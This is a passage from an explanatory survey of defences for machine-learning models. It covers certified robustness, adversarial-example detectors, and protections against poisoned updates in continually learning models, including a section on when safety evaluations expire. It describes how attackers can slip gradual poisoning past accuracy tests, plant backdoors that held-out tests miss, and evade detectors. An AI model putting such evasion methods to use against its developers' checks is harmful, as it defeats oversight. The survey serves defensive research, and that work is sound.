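can alter the final answer. $R$ is the certified radius. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33.

The proof works by finding the worst case. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations. The move does the most damage when the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and the cloud heads straight for it. The share of "cat" answers then falls to

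$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. A boundary of any other shape leaves at least as large a share.

If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 0.99, the radius is 0.58. A change of size 0.25 can lower the share of "cat" answers from 99% to 91% at worst. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the guarantee covers a change of 2/255 to every colour value (an L2 size of 0.43) but not a change of 8/255 (an L2 size of 1.74).

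Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the defender estimates $p$ from a sample. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 copies "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is only 0.95. Classifying one image therefore takes thousands of runs. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p$.

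The guarantee is only that the classifier's answer will not change within the radius, and that answer may still be wrong. The guarantee also applies to only one set of weights, so the developer has to recompute the radius after each update.

### Detecting or cleaning inputs

A detector tries to flag adversarial examples before anyone acts on the classifier's output, without changing the classifier itself. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) describes one of the newest, which protects CLIP when it classifies photographs. Three small models score the activity inside CLIP's layers, and the detector averages their scores. It raises an alarm only if the average is above a threshold and a separate linear classifier also flags the image.

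Wan and Yang set the threshold using 50,000 ordinary images, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Their method guarantees at most a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds this target, provided that later ordinary images come from the same source. The detector raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 other photographs. It caught 99.48% to 100% of successful examples from five attacks with a budget of 3/255. The best competing detector caught 95.56% of the PGD examples but only 59.08% of those from an attack using AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss.

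Even at a rate of 0.027%, a busy service would get many false alarms. If 100 of 10 million images a day were attacks, the detector would raise about 27 false alarms for every attack. The attacks in these tests also tried only to fool CLIP, not to avoid the detector. Tramèr and colleagues completely defeated another detector with an adaptive attack, so VoteAlign's scores are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

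Detectors can also fail when the ordinary images change. An older detector called GeoLID, with its threshold set on ImageNet to target 0.5% false alarms, flagged 57% of ordinary satellite images. Resetting the threshold on satellite images lowered this to 0.2%, but GeoLID then caught only 29% of attacks instead of 84%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the same 2,000 satellite images.

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before classification. In the best-known recent version, the defender adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's change with it. Talluri reports that when Kassis and colleagues (2025) computed the gradients through this process correctly and tested enough random runs, the apparent robustness collapsed. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent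 this. Purification of this kind offers no guarantee about the final answer.

The same mistake can make a training method look better than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% after ordinary training. But adversarial examples made on ordinary networks still fooled the reward-trained networks, so the training had mostly made the examples harder to find. Combining reward training with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone, including against transfer and query attacks.

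### Do old attacks work on new versions?

Updating a model could make the attacker's surrogate outdated, but a small update may change too little to stop the attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that adversarial examples transfer well between versions of a network saved after neighbouring passes through the training data. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches that hijack a self-driving car. The attacker made the patches on one driving model and used them on two others: a model with a somewhat different design, and a copy of that model with 15 more rounds of training. The two targets stood in for changes to a car's software. The patches scored 100% on one measure of success and did about as well on the other as when the attacker knew the target's weights.

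Training a new version from scratch helps more. Retraining Gmail's file classifier from a different random start cut the attack's success rate to 35%, but only until the attacker trained more surrogate models. Changing which parts of a file the classifier read also helped, until an attacker with up to 4,096 surrogates raised the success rate above 90%.

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tried to make successive versions of a model differ. In their scenario, an attacker steals the weights of each version, and the maker replaces it with a new one trained on the same data. They argue that retraining with a new random start or a new order of images leaves the versions too similar, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn much the same thing.

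They therefore added artificial images unrelated to the task to the training data. One version might learn that certain computer-generated pictures also count as cats, and the next version would learn this about different pictures. This gives each version its own irrelevant features, so an attack that works on one is less likely to work on another. The researchers trained 50 candidates and picked a sequence of eight, each time choosing the one that best resisted attacks made on all the earlier versions.

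On average, examples that fooled one version fooled another only 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on images of skin cancer and 2% on faces. The extra pictures lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 92.1% for an ordinary network to 91.4%. But when an attacker had stolen all seven earlier CIFAR-10 versions and attacked them together, the resulting examples fooled the eighth version 75.2% of the time. Adding a filter to detect attacks made on earlier versions lowered this to 22.5%.

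Each new version can therefore give the attacker another surrogate. The danger is greatest when the maker publishes the weights or ships them in a product that customers can take apart. An attacker who never sees the weights gains less from the extra versions, but frequent small updates may not protect much against that attacker either. The experiments used deliberately varied models or new training runs, and none tested successive releases of a real product.

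### Following drift and adding new attacks

Updating also keeps a model accurate as its inputs change. Angioni and colleagues give the example of malware detectors, which makers have to keep retraining because new threats appear so quickly. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware when new and loses two percentage points a month. Without retraining, it would catch an average of 83% over the first year. With monthly retraining, it would average 94%. In practice, the gain depends on how fast the malware changes and how quickly analysts can label it. Retraining also cannot make up for a drift detector that sends analysts the wrong files.

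A maker can also add newly discovered attacks to the training data. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when attacks appear one after another. They hardened a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks, then updated it for three more kinds in turn: spatial attacks (which bend the image by shifting pixels slightly), L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, and recolouring attacks. The table shows robust accuracy after each update. In the last column, the attacker could use whichever of the four attacks worked on each image.

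| Training so far | L2 | Spatial | L-infinity | Recolouring | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Then spatial attacks only | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Then L-infinity attacks only | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Then recolouring attacks only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| All four in turn, with replay and a penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

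Training the network only on the newest attack could undo its resistance to earlier ones. Training against spatial attacks lowered its accuracy against L2 attacks by 24 percentage points. The next update reversed that loss but lowered accuracy against spatial attacks from 54.5% to 11.2%. After four rounds of hardening, an attacker who could choose among the four attacks could still fool the network almost every time.

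The method in the last row avoids most of this. At each update it goes on training against the older attacks, choosing one known attack per batch and favouring those that still cause the most errors. It also adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x'} \|h(x') - h(x_i)\|_2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's list of logits and $x'$ is any altered version of $x_i$ that the current attack allows. The penalty discourages the network from changing its logits much when an attacker changes the image.

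Dai and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the average distances that two attacks can move the logits at most. The difference between the network's losses under the two attacks is then at most

$$M(d_1 + d_2) + D,$$

where $M$ measures how quickly the loss can change with the logits, and $D$ allows for having tested only a sample of images. If neither attack can move the logits far, the network can't do well against one and very badly against the other. The bound doesn't say that the loss is low under either attack, so the network still has to learn to classify the images.

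The penalty also helped against attacks that weren't used in training. A network trained against L2 attacks had a robust accuracy of 48.2% against spatial attacks with the penalty, compared with 2.1% without it. Such protection is useful because a deployed model is exposed from when attackers discover a new method until the maker finishes the update. The penalty roughly doubled the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours.

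The initial training and all three updates took 26.9 hours in total, while training a new network from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image took 61.1 hours. The new network did slightly better when the attacker could use any of the four attacks (37.4% against 34.9%), but worse on average across them. On two other image collections, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

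### When an update undoes the hardening

An update can also make a model easier to fool on some images, even when the update has nothing to do with a new attack. Angioni and colleagues compared seven hardened CIFAR-10 models under an attack budget of 8/255. When they replaced one model with another that was more robust overall, the attacker could fool the new model on roughly 2% to 6% of images that had been safe with the old one. An attacker who failed before the update may therefore have a reason to try again.

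Fine-tuning for accuracy did much more damage. The table shows one update to a more robust model, which was used either as it was or after further training. "Newly vulnerable" images are those that an attack failed on with the old model but succeeded on with the new one.

| Model | Errors on unaltered images | Errors under attack | Newly vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14.66% | 41.55% | – |
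| New model, as it was | 12.89% | 40.65% | 6.30% |
| New model, fine-tuned on ordinary images | 6.77% | 66.10% | 26.10% |
| New model, fine-tuned with a robustness penalty | 11.25% | 40.45% | 6.00% |

The fine-tuning on ordinary images was meant to stop the new model from making mistakes the old one had avoided. It nearly halved the error rate on unaltered images, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have considered the update a success. But errors under attack rose from about 41% to 66%. The method in the last row combined adversarial training with a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs on altered images that the old model had classified correctly. This preserved the robustness but lost most of the accuracy gain.

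The problem is harder when a model learns a series of new tasks and can't go back to its old data. In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences of ten tasks and found that the networks quickly lost robustness on earlier tasks as they learned later ones. Combining a standard defence with a standard method against forgetting did not reliably help. The two could change the weights in conflicting ways, and in some tests the method against forgetting did little better than ordinary training.

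*Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) also finds that adversarial training and continual learning interfere with each other. Adversarial training made a network forget old categories faster, and continual learning with few stored old examples made gradient masking worse. A model's maker could therefore mistake gradient masking for robustness that survived an update.

Ru and colleagues propose protecting the network's slopes as well as its answers. Let $X$ be the numbers that old images produce at the input of one layer, and $\Delta W$ the change that a new task makes to that layer's weights. If $X \Delta W = 0$, the change leaves the layer's output for those images as it was. Their method also requires

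$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial x} \, \Delta W = 0,$$

where $x$ is the original image. This keeps the layer's response to small changes in the image the same too, so a network that was hard to push across a boundary should stay that way. Meeting both conditions exactly could leave no room for learning, so the method enforces them only in the directions that matter most for the old data.

The method preserved robustness better than the combinations the researchers compared it with, but each task adds protected directions and leaves less freedom to learn the next one. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly less accurate on unaltered images than a method that protected only the answers. It also worked only for budgets somewhat smaller than those in most research.

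A maker who updates often can at least test each version against old and new attacks before releasing it. Running AutoAttack every few hours would take a lot of computation. Talluri describes a quicker check by Song and colleagues, which estimates robustness from how well a network separates the categories internally and runs about 30 times faster than PGD. Its rankings of CIFAR-10 models largely agreed with AutoAttack's. But Song and colleagues validated it only on convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers now common in image recognition, so a maker would still need to run a full attack to confirm a transformer's good score.

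## What protects a model that keeps learning from poisoned updates?

Developers can stop poisoned data at several points before an updated model reaches all its users. For example, if a spam filter collects users' reports all day and gets a new version every night, its developer can check who sent each report, discard suspicious ones, limit how much any one report can change the weights, test the new version, and release it to a few users first.

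### Source records and account limits

If the company records where each report came from, after catching a spammer it can delete everything the spammer's accounts sent and retrain from a version saved before the first of those reports. The time of each report is also useful. *Temporal robustness against data poisoning* points out that an attacker can write almost anything in a report but usually can't set the time the company records for it. The paper therefore measures an attack by how long it lasts, from the first poisoned sample to the last, instead of by how many poisoned samples it contains.

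For example, the maker could train nine filters, each on a different month of mail, and take a majority vote. An attack that lasts less than a month can affect at most two of the filters. If at least seven of the nine would have blocked a message without the attack, at least five still will, however many poisoned reports the spammer sends. A boiling-frog attack that continued through all nine months would defeat this defence.

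Limiting how much each account can contribute makes poisoning harder. With a limit of five votes per account, the 200 poisoned votes that changed some of a chatbot's answers would have required 40 accounts. Such a limit stops a lone user but not someone who can buy accounts, and it doesn't apply to a dishonest supplier who provides all the images for a task.

### Filtering unusual data

Before training, the maker can discard examples that look unlike the rest, or whose labels strongly contradict the model's current answer. Suppose the spam filter ignores any report with a loss above 3. If a spammer marks a message with a score of 5 as "not spam", the loss is 5.0, so the filter ignores the report. The spammer who needed eleven mislabelled copies was attacking a message with a score of 0.6, where the loss is 1.0, so all eleven would get through. This method protects the model's confident answers,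 but it also discards honest corrections when those answers are wrong.

An attacker who knows the filter's limit can keep each poisoned example just inside it. The filter then acts like a perturbation budget, since it restricts how extreme each example can be but not how many the attacker sends.

### Limiting the influence of each update

Training programs usually average the gradients in a batch, so a single very large gradient can outweigh all the others. Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. In a batch of 1,000 examples, an attacker's gradient of length 1,000 contributes a vector of length 1 to the average. If the gradient is first clipped to length 1, it contributes a vector of length 0.001.

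Robust aggregation replaces the average with a measure that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median. If five accounts' gradients for one weight are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −9, the average is −1.64 but the median is 0.2.

Both methods work against a few oversized updates, such as those a malicious device might send in federated learning. They are less effective against many accounts that send gradients of ordinary size in the same direction. The median can also stop the model from learning about rare events. If only 11 of 1,000 reports concern a new scam, and no other message contains its words, the median gradient for those words is zero. For the same reason, 11 poisoned reports would have no effect on the filter.

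### Testing on trusted data

The maker can keep a set of messages that trusted people have labelled and that the filter never trains on. If a new version does worse on this set than the old one, the maker doesn't release it. This stops attacks that damage many answers at once, such as accumulative poisoning.

A held-out test can miss a backdoor because none of the test messages contains the trigger. It can also miss an attack on one particular message, or an update that undoes a model's hardening without lowering its accuracy on ordinary messages.

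A series of small changes can get through too. Suppose the maker accepts any drop in accuracy of up to 0.3 percentage points, because scores vary that much by chance. An attacker could then lower accuracy by 0.2 points a night, passing every test, and the filter would lose six points in a month. Comparing each version with one from several months ago would reveal the decline. But as people's mail changes, the maker has to replace the test messages, and if the replacements come from users' reports, the attacker can poison the test as well.

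### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for complaints and then releases it to everyone. This limits the harm from faults that testing missed but ordinary use reveals. It doesn't stop a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until everyone has the new version before using the trigger.

If a poisoned update gets through, the maker can roll back to an earlier version, provided they still have a clean one. A maker who keeps only the last 14 nightly versions can't undo poisoning that began three weeks ago. With good records of where each report came from, they can also retrain the restored version on the honest reports that arrived since, so the filter doesn't lose everything it learned after that version.

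### When poison looks like real change

Most of these defences need some way to distinguish poison from honest data. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied what a learner can guarantee when that is difficult. They considered learners that update their weights by the rule

$$w_t = \arg\min_{w} \left[ L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2} (w - w_{t-1})^\top H_t \, (w - w_{t-1}) \right].$$

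The first term, $L_t(w)$, is the average loss on the new task's data. The second penalizes moving away from the previous weights, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strong the penalty is in each direction. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one example.

A learner converges if its excess risk, the amount by which it does worse than the best possible model, shrinks to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows. The attacker sees the model and each task's data. Hu and Duan describe attacks along three dimensions:

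- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number.
- **Size.** The budget $M$ limits the average squared size of the poison in each attacked task. An attack is unbounded if $M$ grows at least as fast as $T$, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Shift.** A shifted attack pushes the data in a consistent direction. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages to zero.

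| Frequency | Size | Shift | Can the learner guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by checking each task against the last |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and a tailored penalty reduces the error |

The first two rows are the main theorem, which Hu and Duan prove using a learner with a single weight. Each task supplies one number, the true value $w^*$ plus some noise, and the attacker adds $\Delta$ to every one. The learner's new weight is a mixture of its old weight, with share $c_t$, and the new number, with share $1 - c_t$. A larger penalty makes $c_t$ larger. If the starting error is $m_0$, the expected error after $T$ tasks is

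$$m_T = \Delta + (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T)(m_0 - \Delta).$$

Every choice of penalties has one of two problems. If the product of the shares stays above zero, some of the starting error remains forever, even without an attacker. If the product shrinks to zero, the error settles at $\Delta$.

The learner can't detect the shift because the poisoned data look the same as clean data with a different true value. If the true value is 5 and the attacker adds 2, the learner receives numbers scattered around 7, just as it would if the true value were 7 and nobody had interfered. A learner that correctly estimates 7 from the clean data must therefore also estimate 7 from the poisoned data, when the true value is 5.

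If the noise is unbounded, an attacker can cancel the benefit of averaging. Averaging $T$ tasks divides the variance of the noise by $T$, but the attacker can increase the variance in proportion to $T$. Averaging 100 tasks whose noise has a variance of 100 leaves a variance of 1, and so does averaging 10,000 tasks whose noise has a variance of 10,000. This case matters less for photographs, because colour values have a fixed range.

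The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but some of these attacks may do little harm. A small $\Delta$ might not change any of a classifier's answers. In the proof, the attacker also poisons every task. If they poisoned only a random tenth of the tasks, and the learner's penalties were fixed in advance, the expected error would settle at $0.1\Delta$. A learner with extra information, such as a few trusted labels, could tell whether the true value was 5 or 7.

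### Checking each task against the last

When only a few tasks are poisoned, the learner can look for sudden changes. The size of an update is an unreliable sign, though, because a large one may come from a poisoned task or from an honest task that is correcting earlier damage. Hu and Duan remove this ambiguity by comparing two updates in a row. For a learner with one weight and a constant share $c$,

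$$(w_t - w_{t-1}) - c\,(w_{t-1} - w_{t-2}) = (1-c)(z_t - z_{t-1}),$$

where $z_t$ is the value that fits task $t$ alone. The right-hand side depends only on the last two tasks, so earlier poison no longer affects the comparison.

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and earlier poison has left the weight at 9, while the next two tasks are clean and fit a weight of 5. The weight moves to 7 and then to 6, so the updates are −2 and −1. The score is −1 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0, and the learner correctly raises no alarm. If the next task is poisoned and fits a weight of 13, the weight jumps to 9.5 and the score is 3.5 − 0.5 × (−1) = 4.

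The full method uses matrices to make the same comparison for a whole network. It raises an alarm when the score is much higher than its recent average, then restores the weights from before both tasks, because the score doesn't show which one was poisoned. An exact calculation for a network with a million weights would mean storing about three trillion numbers, but an approximation needs only a few million.

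In linear regression, when the attacker changes only labels, Hu and Duan prove that the final excess risk is at most proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ is the total number of tasks. If a tenth of all tasks were poisoned, this limit would grow with $T$ and guarantee nothing, which agrees with the theorem. The check is also a poor defence against a boiling-frog attack, because each poisoned task differs only slightly from the one before.

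### Reducing sensitivity to noise

If nearly every task contains bounded noise, discarding suspicious tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. The attacker does the most damage by putting the noise where the model is most sensitive. A spam filter, for example, sees few examples of a rare word, so noise in those examples can change the word's weight a lot. Hu and Duan's second defence increases the penalty in the most sensitive directions until the attacker gains equally from all of them. They prove an advantage over a standard penalty in a special case where the protected directions stay the same. The error bounds for both methods shrink in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, so the defence lowers the error without changing how fast it falls as tasks accumulate.

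The tests of both defences used CIFAR images divided into 100 tasks of 500 images each. For CIFAR-100, a pretrained vision transformer turned each image into 768 numbers, and only the last layer kept learning. For CIFAR-10, a small network was trained from scratch. When ten of the 100 tasks were poisoned with a shift, the task-to-task check found all ten on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy looked stable during the attack while the check's score rose sharply, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the attack.

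These tests favoured the check in two ways. Hu and Duan shuffled each collection before dividing it, so honest tasks were much alike. In a stream with real drift, honest tasks would differ more and probably cause more false alarms. And on CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 directly to each of the 768 numbers, a crude change that someone who could only submit photographs might not be able to make.

In the experiments, a method that replays stored examples did better than EWC against the occasional shifted attacks, because its clean old examples limited how far the model could move. It did worse when the attacker added carefully chosen noise to every task. Accuracy fell less under that noise with the second defence than with either method.

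### Certificates against attackers who watch the model learn

A poisoning certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage an attacker can do. Some certificates are loose, such as the one in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which always holds but may fail to certify a safe model. Earlier certificates assumed that the attacker chooses all the poison before training begins. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed a certificate for attackers who see every update and adjust.

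In their model, each new data point has a fixed probability $\epsilon$ of coming from the attacker, who knows everything the learner has done so far. The attacker can choose any point within a stated limit, such as one that an outlier filter enforces. The attacker wants to maximise the average loss $\ell(\theta)$ over a very long run, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Bose and colleagues prove that for any function $\lambda$ of the weights, this average can't exceed

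$$\sup_{\theta,\, z} \left\{ \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \right\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's point and $\theta'$ the weights after the next update. Over a long run that settles into a steady pattern, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out. The average loss therefore equals the average of the expression in braces, which can't be higher than its largest value. The defender looks for a $\lambda$ that makes the limit as low as possible.

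Suppose, for example, that a learner estimates an average using a learning rate of 0.001. Honest numbers have a variance of 1, and the attacker supplies 5% of the data, within 10 of the true average. With $\lambda(\theta) = 1000(\theta - \mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the true average, the formula limits the mean squared error to about 0.256. An attacker who ignores the learner and always submits the true average plus 10 achieves about 0.253. Watching the model can therefore increase the error by at most about 0.003, and the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.5 in both cases.

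Classifiers are harder to certify. Bose and colleagues calculated upper limits on the loss of linear classifiers that separate two kinds of images, using 30 features from a pretrained network and 1% to 5% poisoned data. They then attacked the classifiers with FGSM, PGD and flipped labels. The loss always stayed below the certified limit, so the loss from the strongest possible attack lies between what they observed and that limit. The loss they used is never smaller than the error rate, so a limit of 0.3 would guarantee at most 30% errors, while a limit of 1 or more would guarantee nothing about the error rate.

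The certificates also helped to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, since poor choices left the classifier much easier to poison. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a blog post by ServiceNow, which employs one of the researchers, suggests uses in fraud detection and in learning from human feedback. The paper tests a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers, but it leaves deep networks to future work. The proof also assumes that the honest data always come from the same distribution, whereas the maker of a spam filter keeps updating it because that distribution changes.

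### When does a safety evaluation expire?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that a safety evaluation describes only the weights the evaluators tested. Its example is a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. The assistant might learn from security researchers how to break into computers. It might also learn to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason and are happier when the assistant complies. Either change could make the original results out of date, even without an attacker.

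*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning removes the "last-mover advantage" that safety measures currently have. Developers can add safety training near the end of training, when nothing later will overwrite it, but a model that keeps learning has no final step.

The Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned from each update, separating the parts of a model that handle safety from the parts that keep learning, and giving regulators continuous access. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

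Drift bounds need a good measure of how far the model has moved. The eleven mislabelled copies of one spam message got it delivered by lowering ten word weights by only about 0.06 each. Ordinary learning would keep exceeding any limit on total weight change strict enough to catch that, so the maker would also need to track changes in the filter's answers. Update logs, like source records, would help trace the cause afterwards.

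A developer can avoid much of the problem by batching updates and testing each new version before release, as Cursor does with its coding model. Each version then stays fixed while people use it, so evaluators can test the same model that people are using. The Initiative itself accepts that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that developers' policies already specify when to test, including before and after deployment.

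How well this works depends on whether testing can keep pace with releases. A release every five hours means about 1,750 versions a year, too many for experts to examine thoroughly. The maker would have to run quick tests on every version and save the full evaluation for larger changes, so a harmful change that the quick tests missed could remain in use until the next full evaluation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that developers can comprehensively test a narrow system after each learning step. A shared spam filter is close to this case. They argue that this is infeasible for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately for each user, because a million users could mean a million different models. They propose running such systems through long simulated histories before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to predict how deployed copies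 will change. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, and pause or reverse its learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict. But Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour, and that a rare sequence of inputs could have effects that no simulation revealed.

Products can also change after launch without continuous learning. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of how models from ten developers respond to harmless and hazardous biology questions. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A developer can change a product's filters or instructions without retraining the model, so an evaluation may need repeating even when the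 model's weights are fixed.
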